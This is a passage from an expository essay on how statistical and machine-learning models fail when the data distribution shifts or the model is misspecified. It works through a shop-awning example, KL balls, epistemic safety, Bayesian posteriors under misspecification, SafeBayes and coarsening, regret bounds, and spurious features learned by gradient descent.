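Weighting also fails if the relation between the inputs and the outcome has changed. Whether this relation changes can depend on which variables the dataset contains. Electricity use still depends on the recorded temperature in the same way after a new editor changes the newspaper's weather coverage. This is covariate shift, and weighting would reduce the coefficient on coverage to zero if coverage no longer followed the weather.

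The shop's awning is different because nobody recorded the temperature. If the owner leaves it out all year, the share of cold drinks on days with the awning out falls from 82 to 50 per cent. Weighting would double the influence of the old days with the awning out and discard the rest, so the model would still predict 82 per cent. If the dataset had included the temperature, the owner's decision would have been a covariate shift. Nobody could detect the problem from the target inputs alone, because they show that the awning is always out but not what customers buy.

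Chen and Xia propose a separate measure for each kind of change. They use optimal transport to pair source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within pairs is about as small as possible. That distance measures the shift in the inputs, and the difference in outcomes within pairs measures the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of each measure, where the multiples depend on how steeply the predictions and the loss can vary.

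Chen and Xia applied this to a contest to predict the temperatures at which mutated enzymes change state. They trained a network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on each of 120 others. The measured change in the relation was large, and they conclude that it caused the network's failure to generalise.

That conclusion may be too strong, because their second measure can be large even when the relation is the same everywhere. If inputs from [0, 1] on the parabola are paired in any way with inputs from [1, 2], the outcomes differ by 2 on average, since the mean of x² is 1/3 on the first interval and 7/3 on the second. The measured change in the relation is then 2, although both sets of points lie on the same curve. Noise in the outcomes can inflate the estimate further. The bound on the error remains valid, but it doesn't show whether the relation differs between the enzymes or only the inputs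 do.

### Three definitions of a nearby world

All these methods need a known target distribution. Often the analyst has none and wants a model that will still work after any realistic change in the data. Steinhardt's test across counterfactual worlds requires only that the worlds be reasonable, but he doesn't define "reasonable". The term can be made precise in at least three ways.

One way is to count every distribution within a fixed distance of the data's distribution, a set mathematicians call a ball. If the distance is KL divergence, the analyst can choose a radius and then calculate the ball from the data's distribution. Three possible changes at the shop show how poorly this can match our judgement. The divergences below are from the new records to the old ones, and the records contain only the awning and the drinks.

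| Change at the shop | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| The shop opens only on warm days | 0.51 |
| The owner leaves the awning out every day | 0.96 |
| Customers want hot drinks on warm days and cold drinks on cool days | 0.97 |

The owner could leave the awning out tomorrow, but a complete reversal of everyone's tastes is very unlikely. The two changes are almost equally far away, so practically any ball that includes the first also includes the second. A model that must do well throughout such a ball must therefore also do well under the reversal, which makes its ordinary predictions somewhat worse.

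A different choice of distance can reverse the order. Suppose every waterbird picture in the source data has a photographer's signature. A waterbird picture without one is impossible under the source distribution, so a collection of unsigned waterbird pictures is infinitely far away in KL divergence. The same collection is very close under optimal transport with distance measured in pixels, because removing a signature changes only a small part of each image. Optimal transport also depends on the units. If a dataset contains temperatures and prices, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit makes changes in temperature count for more.

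Another definition, based on causes, is that a nearby world results from intervening on a single variable other than the outcome, while everything else works as before. Leaving the awning out qualifies, but reversing the customers' tastes does not, because it changes how the outcome itself comes about. This definition matches the judgement about the shop much better. However, it requires knowledge of what causes what, and it sets no limit on the size of the intervention, so heating the town to 200 degrees would also qualify.

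Steinhardt regards interventions as only one kind of counterfactual. Circumstances may also change which cases enter the records, even if the cases themselves stay the same. Opening the shop only on warm days is an example.

Selection produces covariate shift if it depends only on the recorded inputs, but it changes the apparent relation between inputs and outcome if it depends on the outcome. Suppose a clinic records every patient who has a disease but only one in ten patients without it. The odds of disease in its records are ten times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 10 per cent appears to have a risk of 53 per cent. In a correct logistic regression, this only raises the constant term by log 10, and anyone who knows the selection rates can subtract that amount. When the model is wrong, the other coefficients may change as well.

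Selection can only change the proportions of cases that already exist, which gives it a natural limit that interventions lack. But it also leaves out anything new, so it would be a poor definition for someone planning a timber auction under untried rules.

### Safety in the theory of knowledge

Philosophers have faced a similar question about knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief, but most people would deny that she knows the time. Ernest Sosa, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999), proposed that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the person would not easily have held the belief without its being true. Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), put this in terms of possible worlds, requiring the belief to be true in nearly all nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. Her belief about the time is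 not safe, because she could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong.

The commuter who judges by the neighbour's car may be right every morning for a year. Whether each belief was safe depends on how easily the neighbour could have changed jobs, and a year of correct predictions gives little evidence of how easily that could have happened.

The condition also covers overfitting if the nearby worlds include those where the same source produced a different sample. For example, an analyst who believes a coin is biased after seeing seven heads in ten tosses could easily have seen five. To apply the condition to a fitted model, we must therefore decide whether its parameters stay fixed across worlds or the analyst refits it in each one. The condition tests the model under changed circumstances if the parameters stay fixed, but it tests the training method if the analyst refits.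 A line refitted on [1, 2] would pass easily because it would adopt the steeper slope.

Safety differs from predictive accuracy because an improbable error can still be a close possibility. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. A forecaster who gives each ticket a 99.9999 per cent chance of losing has an average log loss of about 0.000015 nats per ticket, which is almost perfect. Yet many philosophers deny that a ticket holder knows before the draw that she will lose, because very little would have to be different for her to win. On this view, closeness depends on how much would have to change, which is also what separated the owner's decision about the awning from the reversal of tastes.

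For forecasting, I would give probability more weight than Pritchard does, because a weather service that fails once in a million days is excellent.

 A forecaster can accept such failures in a way that a theory of knowledge perhaps cannot.

### Whether the data can settle which worlds count

In an example Alvin Goldman published in 1976, a driver looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of barn façades. He correctly believes it is a barn, but he could easily have been looking at a façade. In an ordinary district he would have the same visual evidence, and his belief would be safe. Whether his belief is safe therefore depends on facts about his surroundings that his evidence does not contain.

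The same argument works for a fitted model. If the temperature is left out of the shop's records, two different explanations can produce exactly the same records of the awning and the drinks. In the first, warm weather leads the owner to put the awning out and customers to buy cold drinks. In the second, the owner puts the awning out on half the days at random, and people who sit under it prefer cold drinks.

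Maximum likelihood gives the awning the same coefficient in either case, however many days the records cover. If the owner leaves the awning out all year, cold drinks will make up 50 per cent of sales under the first explanation and 82 per cent under the second. The records alone cannot determine which will happen, so they cannot determine whether the awning is a spurious predictor.

An analyst can define a ball around the data without a causal explanation, but still has to choose the distance measure and the radius. The ball is the same under both explanations, so the analyst cannot use it to tell which is correct.

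A better reply is that richer data would help. If the first explanation is right, a record of the temperature would show that the awning is a proxy. The analyst would still need to know that the awning does not affect the temperature. This is obvious for an awning, but it is much less obvious whether a treatment has affected a patient's blood pressure measured after treatment began.

Records from different periods or places also show which changes have happened before. For example, the birth records from 2016 and 2024 show how much the characteristics of mothers changed in eight years. Past changes are good evidence about similar changes in future, but the distribution may later change in a way that the records don't include.

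So the claim holds for passive records from a single source, and it weakens as the analyst adds background knowledge or data from changed conditions. The shop owner could not learn which explanation of the awning is right from even a century of ordinary records, but could find out by leaving the awning out on thirty days chosen at random through the year and checking sales on those days.

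## Whether Bayesian averaging removes the problem

Maximum likelihood keeps only one setting of the parameters. A Bayesian analysis gives every hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies it by the likelihood, and rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution, and a Bayesian prediction is an average over it.

Bayesian averaging reduces overfitting. If an event has not happened in 100 observations, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, while averaging with a uniform prior over that probability gives it 1/102. Averaging does much less to reduce misspecification error, because every hypothesis in the average comes from the same wrong family.

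### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false

Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior probability, and their KL divergences from the truth are D₁ and D₂. The log posterior odds of the first over the second are the difference between their total log losses, which is about n(D₂ − D₁) after n observations. The odds in favour of the nearer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially, even if it is far from the truth.

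Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the hypotheses nearest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. For straight lines fitted to the parabola on [0, 1], the nearest hypothesis is x − 1/6. With enough data, the posterior concentrates around that line, and the posterior average predicts as badly on [1, 2] as maximum likelihood does.

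The width of the posterior can also be wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that in large samples the posterior has the textbook covariance J⁻¹/n, not the sandwich covariance. For example, if a Gaussian model fixes the variance at 1 but the data have variance 4, a 95 per cent Bayesian interval contains the true mean in only about 67 per cent of samples.

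### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Berk also showed that when several hypotheses are equally the closest to the truth, the posterior need not converge. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an analyst who considers only two hypotheses, a 40 per cent chance of heads and a 60 per cent chance. Both have a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the truth, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

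Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If 10,000 tosses give 5,025 heads, there are 50 more heads than tails, and the odds are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one. About 62 per cent of samples of this size have an imbalance at least that large, in one direction or the other.

The log odds follow a random walk with steps of 0.405. Their typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses, but their sign is random. If the tossing continues forever, the posterior will keep swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and in the other. Yang and Zhu calculated how rarely it favors neither hypothesis strongly.

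| Tosses | Samples in which neither hypothesis exceeds 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% |

An exact tie is unusual, but a near tie causes similar trouble. If the hypotheses are 42 and 60 per cent, the first is nearer to the truth and will eventually get almost all the probability. With 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis still gets a probability above 99 per cent in about 15 per cent of samples. This happens in more than 1 per cent of samples at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. The problem arises only when the two hypotheses err in opposite directions. When Yang and Zhu compared 40 with 42 per cent, which are both too low, the better one won without these reversals.

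Resampling gives a less extreme answer. If the analyst repeatedly draws 10,000 tosses with replacement from the sample with 5,025 heads, heads outnumber tails in about 69 per cent of the resamples. Over many samples from a fair coin, this percentage is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so it still varies by luck but is seldom near 0 or 100.

### Spurious certainty about evolutionary trees

Researchers use DNA from living species to infer the tree of their common ancestry, and Yang and Zhu wanted to explain why Bayesian methods often give one tree a probability close to 100 per cent. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA positions. That tree was plausible, but in other cases different models of how DNA changes have given near-certainty to conflicting trees from the same data.

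To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated four species whose lineages all split at the same moment. The analysis allowed only the three possible trees in which the lineages split in pairs, so all three were equally wrong. It also assumed that every DNA position changes at the same rate, although the simulated rates varied. With the longest sequences, one of the three trees had a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 97 per cent of the 1,000 datasets.

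In a more realistic simulation, one of the three trees was correct, but two of the splits came very close together. The analysis again assumed equal rates. A wrong tree received more than 99 per cent of the posterior probability in 3.8 per cent of datasets with 1,000 positions and in 16.6 per cent of those with 10,000. The analysis would favour the correct tree with enough data, but increasing the number of positions from 1,000 to 10,000 made confident mistakes more than four times as common.

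Another possible explanation for the extreme posteriors is that neighbouring DNA positions may not change independently, in which case the analysis overstates how much information the sequences contain. Yang and Zhu reply that this should affect genes more than the DNA between them, yet the DNA between genes produces the more extreme posteriors. Their reply weakens this explanation without ruling it out, and they claim only that near ties between wrong models may be a major factor.

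### When the average predicts worse than one of its members

With only two hypotheses, near-certainty in the wrong one does limited damage to predictions, since the two are about equally good. Regression with many inputs can go wrong in a more costly way. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated an outcome that depended on four of 50 inputs:

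Y = 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

The Bayesian analysis averaged over linear models that assumed constant noise variance and used the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. Each simulated observation was equally likely to be "easy", with every input and the outcome exactly zero, or noisy, with a noise variance of 1/20. The best model in the family has the four correct coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of observation.

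The posterior favoured models with many needless inputs, even though the easy observations lie exactly on the correct line. Over roughly the first 100 observations, the squared error of the averaged prediction was about three times that of the best model. The posterior recovered in larger samples, but recovery took longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of inputs to 100. When the noise really was constant, the extra inputs did no harm.

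The average had a lower total log loss than the best single model during the period when its squared error was so poor. A model with many inputs fits the noisy observations closely, so its estimated noise variance is small and it gives the easy observations a very high probability density. At other inputs, uncertainty about the many coefficients makes the prediction wider. The average therefore imitates noise that depends on the inputs, which no single model in the family can represent. The needless inputs improve the log loss in much the same way that newspaper coverage helped in the electricity example.

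Grünwald and van Ommen describe their design as "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed on how often such failures occur in real data. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also did badly when used to choose the number of inputs, so the failure was not specific to Bayesian methods.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one before multiplying by the prior, which reduces the influence of the data relative to the prior. In the coin example, w = 0.5 lowers the odds from 640 million to one to about 25,000 to one. No fixed power is enough for every sample size, because the log odds still grow with the square root of the number of tosses.

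The change needs some justification, since Bayes' rule has no such power in it. Jewson reviews one in which the posterior is the distribution q over hypotheses that minimises

E_q[total log loss] + KL(q ‖ prior).

This definition does not require any hypothesis to be true. An analyst can then give the log loss less weight or replace it with a robust criterion such as the density power divergence. The definition does not specify the right weight, and the weight determines how confident the posterior is.

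Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which tries a range of values on the data.

1. For each candidate power, go through the observations in order and compute the posterior from the earlier ones.
2. Score that posterior on the next observation by averaging the log losses of the individual hypotheses, instead of taking the log loss of their average.
3. Choose the power with the lowest total score.

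The second step matters because an average can have a low log loss even when every hypothesis in it predicts badly. Averaging does not lower the loss that SafeBayes uses to choose the power. When Grünwald and van Ommen instead chose the power by the ordinary log loss of the averaged prediction, they got a value close to 1 and the problem remained.

In the regression with easy observations, SafeBayes soon found the four useful inputs. It needed about twice as much data as in the experiment with constant noise, which is reasonable because half the observations contain almost no information. SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian averaging in the main experiment when the model was correct.

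SafeBayes takes more computation than the ordinary posterior, since it computes 2,500 posteriors for the 25 candidate powers of the main experiment and 100 observations. The proof that it converges to the best model also requires a limit on how much the hypotheses' probabilities can differ, and Gaussian regression does not satisfy that requirement. Grünwald and van Ommen advise people who care only about log loss to keep the ordinary posterior.

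Other methods choose w so that the posterior has the right width. When the model fixes the variance at 1 and the data have variance 4, w = 1/4 gives the correct standard error. Jewson points out that a single w generally cannot do this for several parameters at once. In the Los Angeles regression, w would have to be about 0.47 for commercial land and 3.0 for median income to match the sandwich standard errors. Even with a perfect choice of w, the posterior would still centre on the pseudo-true parameter in large samples, so the line fitted to the parabola on [0, 1] would still have a slope of 1.

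### Conditioning on data close to those observed

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive a power from an explicit assumption about the error in the model. They suppose that ideal data would follow the model exactly, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of them. Instead of conditioning on the observed data, they condition on the ideal data having been within some KL divergence R of them. Since R is unknown, it gets an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately the ordinary one with the likelihood raised to the power

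α/(α + n).

When n is much smaller than α, the power is close to 1. However large n gets, the data carry no more weight than α observations would.

The analyst sets α by deciding how large an error to tolerate. For a coin that would ideally be fair, tolerating a shift of about ε in the share of heads gives α = 1/(2ε²). Miller and Dunson use ε = 0.02, so α = 1,250, to compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that it could have any bias. Suppose corruption raises the observed share of heads to 51 per cent. With unlimited data, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair goes to zero, but the coarsened one stays at about 96 per cent. If the share is 56 per cent, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened probability falls to about 0.3 per cent.

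The method also works for the hypotheses of 40 and 60 per cent heads. An analyst who accepts that each hypothesis may be wrong by 0.1 sets α = 50, and the 5,025 heads then give odds of only 1.1 to one.

The drawback is that no amount of data can make the analyst certain. If the coin really lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of that hypothesis level off at about 58 to one, even after a million tosses. Miller and Dunson consider some permanent uncertainty appropriate when the data may be corrupt, but concede that the posterior is too spread out if the corruption is smaller than expected.

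In harder problems the analyst may not know what tolerance to choose. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, object that finding a suitable value by trial and error can mean running a slow simulation dozens of times. They add that coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness and failed in some simple cases in their experiments.

### A larger hypothesis space, or a better one

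Some Bayesians would say that these repairs don't address the cause of the problem, which is that the analyst left out the true hypothesis. Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses it is given, so they would have the analyst add the missing one. Yang and Zhu acknowledge this position, which treats the spurious certainty as a "user error".

This is right for the coin. If the prior covers every possible share of heads, the posterior gathers around 50 per cent and the paradox disappears. Giving some prior probability to a simultaneous split would also resolve the paradox in the first tree simulation. But biologists may find a simultaneous split implausible, and Yang and Zhu warn that including it makes the posterior extremely sensitive to its prior probability.

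A larger hypothesis space can also make matters worse, as it did in the regression experiment. Going from 50 to 100 inputs added many hypotheses, but all of them still assumed constant noise. Allowing the noise to vary would have helped. A general protection is to use a family that contains every average of its members, so that averaging cannot produce a distribution outside the family. Grünwald and van Ommen note that for Gaussian regression this would mean allowing every mixture of Gaussians as the noise, which is impractical.

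Very flexible models usually still make some assumption of this kind, such as the Gaussian components that led to extra clusters in mixture models. Jewson adds that a flexible model may lack the structure that made a simple one easy to interpret, and that even some very complex models can be misspecified.

In the example of the shop's awning, a larger space of explanations avoids false confidence but does not give a useful answer. Suppose a Bayesian includes two explanations of the sales records, in which the awning either follows the weather or itself attracts people who want cold drinks. The records fit both equally well, so their probabilities stay at the prior. With equal priors, the forecast for a year with the awning always out is 66 per cent cold drinks, halfway between the two explanations' forecasts of 50 and 82. This is better than the confident 82 per cent of maximum likelihood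 because it shows that the answer is uncertain, but the figure depends on the prior.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi reject the assumption that the prior must include the true hypothesis. They argue that Bayesian inference is useful for fitting a model, but that analysts should then try to refute the model and replace it if it fails. A common test is to simulate new datasets from the posterior and see whether the real data look like them. The hypothesis of 60 per cent heads predicts about 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of 49. The observed 5,025 is about 20 standard deviations away, so the hypothesis fails this test, although the posterior odds were 640 million to one in its favour.

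The same approach would have detected the problem in the regression. By about 90 observations, the average's log loss was lower than the best single model's by a margin that would have a probability below e⁻³⁰ if the prior and the model were right. Plotting the data would have revealed the problem more quickly, since half the observations were exactly zero.

Model checking is less decisive when nobody has a better model. Yang and Zhu point out that biologists already check their models in this way and have refined them for three decades, yet the extreme probabilities persist. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his own philosophy underdeveloped, and Shalizi's *Misspecification in Statistical Models* lists model checking among the things he wants to understand better.

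A check also detects only errors that show up in the available data, so a model that predicts cold-drink sales from the awning would pass every test on the old records.

### What a regret bound promises

Steinhardt has defended frequentist methods against the charge that they need a correct model, and his main example is online learning. A forecaster makes one prediction at a time, sees the outcome, and competes with N other predictors whose advice is available before each round. The forecaster's regret is the difference between their own total loss and that of the predictor who turns out to have done best. If each loss is a convex function of the prediction and lies between 0 and 1, a standard method keeps the average regret after T rounds below

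√(log N / 2T).

With a billion predictors and 10,000 rounds, this is about 0.03. The guarantee holds however the outcomes arise, even if an adversary chooses them.

For log loss, ordinary Bayesian averaging has a guarantee of the same kind, and the proof is short.

1. Give each of the N predictors a prior probability of 1/N. The average then gives the whole sequence of outcomes a probability equal to 1/N times the sum of the probabilities that the predictors give it.
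2. That sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the average gives the sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best predictor gives it.
3. Taking minus the logarithm, the total log loss of the average exceeds that of the best predictor by at most log N.

The proof does not refer to a true distribution. The bound guarantees only that the Bayesian predicts nearly as well as the best predictor in the class. In the coin example, the Bayesian who considers 40 and 60 per cent loses at most 0.69 nats more than the better hypothesis over all 10,000 tosses. But with 5,025 heads, the better hypothesis loses 194 nats more than a forecaster who always says 50 per cent.

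Somebody therefore has to choose a good class, because including every possible predictor does not work. For T yes-or-no outcomes there are 2ᵀ possible sequences, and with one predictor for each, the log-loss bound allows an average regret of 0.69 nats per round, which is as bad as guessing. Choosing the class takes much the same judgement as choosing a prior.

The bound also concerns only the sequence that occurred. Suppose a shop owner averages two forecasters. One predicts that cold drinks will make up 82 per cent of sales when the awning is out and 18 per cent when it is in, and the other always predicts 50 per cent. After 1,000 ordinary sales, the awning forecaster is ahead by about 222 nats. The owner then leaves the awning out permanently, and the true share of cold drinks settles at 50 per cent. The awning forecaster's lead now shrinks by about 0.26 nats per sale, so it lasts for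 roughly another 840 sales. For most of that time, the average still predicts about 82 per cent cold drinks.

The regret bound holds throughout, so over all 1,840 sales the average has lost at most 0.69 nats more than the better of the two forecasters. This total counts the awning forecaster's early successes as much as its later failures. If the owner had stopped updating the weights after the first 1,000 sales, the bound would not have covered the later ones.

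The owner could shorten the delay by adding forecasters that base their predictions on the awning up to a particular sale and predict 50 per cent from then on. Having 2,000 of these, one for each possible switching point, raises the permitted regret to only 7.6 nats, and the average would adapt within a few dozen sales of the change. But the owner must have anticipated this kind of change, and the average still adapts only after some bad predictions. An owner deciding whether to leave the awning out has no sales from the new arrangement yet, and a small regret on the old sales doesn't guarantee good predictions of the new ones.

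## Large neural networks: wrong model or too many good fits?

A straight line cannot fit a parabola, but a large neural network can represent a parabola and a vast range of other curves, so misspecification might matter less as models grow. Ge and colleagues therefore regard large models as "approximately" well-specified, in which case their optimality theorem would apply to much of current practice.

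The argument is plausible on the training distribution. If a flexible network replaces the straight line, then with enough data it will fit x² on [0, 1] as closely as we like. But the same network can represent a curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then continues in a straight line with slope 2. Both curves have the same log loss on [0, 1], but at x = 2 the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 3. The larger family has removed the misspecification error, but the data no longer determine the prediction at x = 2.

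### Many predictors that fit equally well

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with cases where good performance in training requires a spurious feature. For example, Winkler and colleagues (2019) found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The surgeons may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the best predictor on those photographs would use the ink. When a procedure is underspecified, a predictor that ignores the spurious feature would do just as well in training, but the procedure may return one that uses it.

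A correct model can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic with a standard model in which the disease spreads at a rate β and each person stays infectious for D days, and they fit the same model to the early case counts. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the counts determine little except that difference. If the growth rate is 0.1 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 5 fits as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. But at the peak, about 6 per cent of the population is infectious in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. In the simulations, the starting guess for D determined the forecast.

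Linear models can have the same problem. Geneticists predict traits from many genetic variants, which occur in clusters so correlated that one variant can stand in for the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye by choosing different variants to represent each cluster. The predictors did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on non-British participants varied far more. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British participants would have helped little with non-British participants.

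For image classifiers, they changed only the random seed, which sets details such as the initial weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The table gives the average accuracy on several test sets, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

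| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet. The training data therefore did not fully determine how the copies would behave on these tests.

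But the seed explains little of the failure itself. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points on average, and copies differed from that average by only 2 or 3. D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a conservative test because training can lead to the same kind of predictor every time, even when other kinds would do equally well. Agreement between copies is therefore not evidence against underspecification, although differences between them are evidence for it.

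### How training chooses among them

Suppose a core feature x₁ always equals the outcome y, and in the training data a spurious feature x₂ always equals 2y. The prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is perfect on the training data whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so all such weights have the same likelihood. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If both weights start at zero, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁ because its input is twice as large. Training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4.

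The spurious feature then supplies 80 per cent of the prediction. If its sign later reverses, the model will predict −0.6y. If the analyst had recorded x₂ in units twice as large, so that x₂ = y, each feature would have supplied half the prediction. Changing the units does not affect which predictions the family can represent or their likelihoods, but it changes which of the perfect fits gradient descent finds.

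In classification, training also favors large margins. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its weights by a constant above one always lowers the log loss, so the loss has no minimum. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights still converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example.

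The classifier with the largest margin can rely on a spurious feature even when some training examples contradict that feature. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, 1 or −1. The spurious feature is twice as large and has the same sign as the label in 95 per cent of examples. Each example also has private details, which no other example shares, like the grain of a photograph. These details have a squared length of 1,000. The table shows the classifier with the largest margin, scaled so that every training example has a score of 1. A positive score means a correct classification.

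| Training examples | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Score on new agreeing example | Score on new contradicting example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.79 | −0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With 1,000 examples, the classifier gets the whole training set right but misclassifies every new example whose spurious feature contradicts its label. It uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises details unique to each of the 50 exceptions. Its margin is almost twice that of a classifier that uses only the core feature. Without those unique details to memorise, the exceptions would force the weight on the spurious feature to zero.

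*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) calls this kind of imbalance a geometric skew. It also describes a statistical skew, in which the number of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label gives that feature a weight that gradient descent takes a very long time to remove. Either skew is enough to make gradient descent rely on the spurious feature. Without either skew, gradient descent does not rely on it, at least for linear models on tasks in which the core feature fully determines the label.

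The failure in the table shrinks as the data grow, so it counts as overfitting. It would not shrink if the training distribution contained no contradicting examples, because the two features would then predict equally well in any amount of data.

### A shortcut learned before the rule

In the examples so far, both features were equally simple. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a spurious feature that is simpler than the true rule. Each example has d inputs, all equal to 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither input alone predicts the label. The third input, the shortcut, equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

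The network has two layers. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and the second layer takes a weighted average of the results. Four units are enough to compute XOR exactly, so the family contains a perfect classifier. Training uses log loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising.

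The theorem applies when d is large, the initial weights and the steps are small, and each batch contains well over d examples. λ must also shrink faster than 1/log d, which makes contradicting examples very rare. Training with step size η then has three stages.

1. For about √(log d / d)/η steps, each unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's weight in the output. Every unit then pushes the prediction towards the shortcut.
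2. For about (log log d)/η further steps, the weights on the shortcut grow geometrically. The weights for XOR also grow geometrically, but the shortcut has a head start larger by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage, the network predicts from the shortcut alone on nearly all inputs.
3. For the rest of training, the network's confidence in the shortcut holds back the learning of XOR. An example affects the gradient in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. For examples that agree with the shortcut this probability is soon close to zero, and the others are too rare to compensate.

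Training lasts up to about (log d)/η steps. Margalit Glasgow showed in 2024 that this is long enough to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. With the shortcut, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples that agree with the shortcut and zero on examples that contradict it.

The log loss is lowest for a network that uses XOR, which would bring it down to zero. A network that uses only the shortcut does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 1 − λ, which results in the loss in the second column below. The last column shows when the weight for XOR would overtake the weight on the shortcut, as calculated by LaBonte and Muthukumar in a simplified model of a single unit. The times are numbers of steps multiplied by the step size, for an initial XOR weight of 0.001.

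| Examples that contradict the shortcut | Log loss with the shortcut alone (nats) | Time until XOR overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 571 |

So the theorem shows only that SGD has not learned XOR by the time it would have without the shortcut. It does not rule out that SGD learns XOR later. For the full network, it is still unknown what happens when λ stays fixed as d grows. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network did learn XOR when λ was large enough. Its units split into two groups, one for XOR and one for the shortcut, and the shortcut group remained after the XOR group had formed.

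The bottom row also shows that an "approximately" well-specified model can still predict poorly when the data change. When λ is 0.1 per cent, a family of models that could use only the shortcut would come within 0.008 nats of the truth. If the shortcut later became uninformative, those models would be right half the time and have an average log loss of about 3.5 nats.

### Changing only the step size

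If the optimiser is responsible, changing it should change the result even when the data, the network and the loss stay the same. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate, or step size, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025). One of their datasets contains digits whose colour matches the digit in 97.5 per cent of the training images. In most experiments they trained every network until it classified the whole training set correctly, then tested it on images where the spurious feature was uninformative.

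Larger steps gave higher accuracy on these tests across several datasets and types of network, up to the point where training became unstable. All the networks had perfect training accuracy, so an analyst could not have used that score to identify which one relied on colour.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the benefit to confident mistakes. Early in training the network relies on the spurious feature, and large steps quickly make it very confident. Log loss is very high for confident errors. Suppose a two-class network follows the spurious feature on every image, and 2.5 per cent of the images contradict it. If the network assigns its answers a probability of 73 per cent, the contradicting images account for about 10 per cent of the total loss. At 99.3 per cent, they account for about 95 per cent, so the next steps mostly correct those errors.

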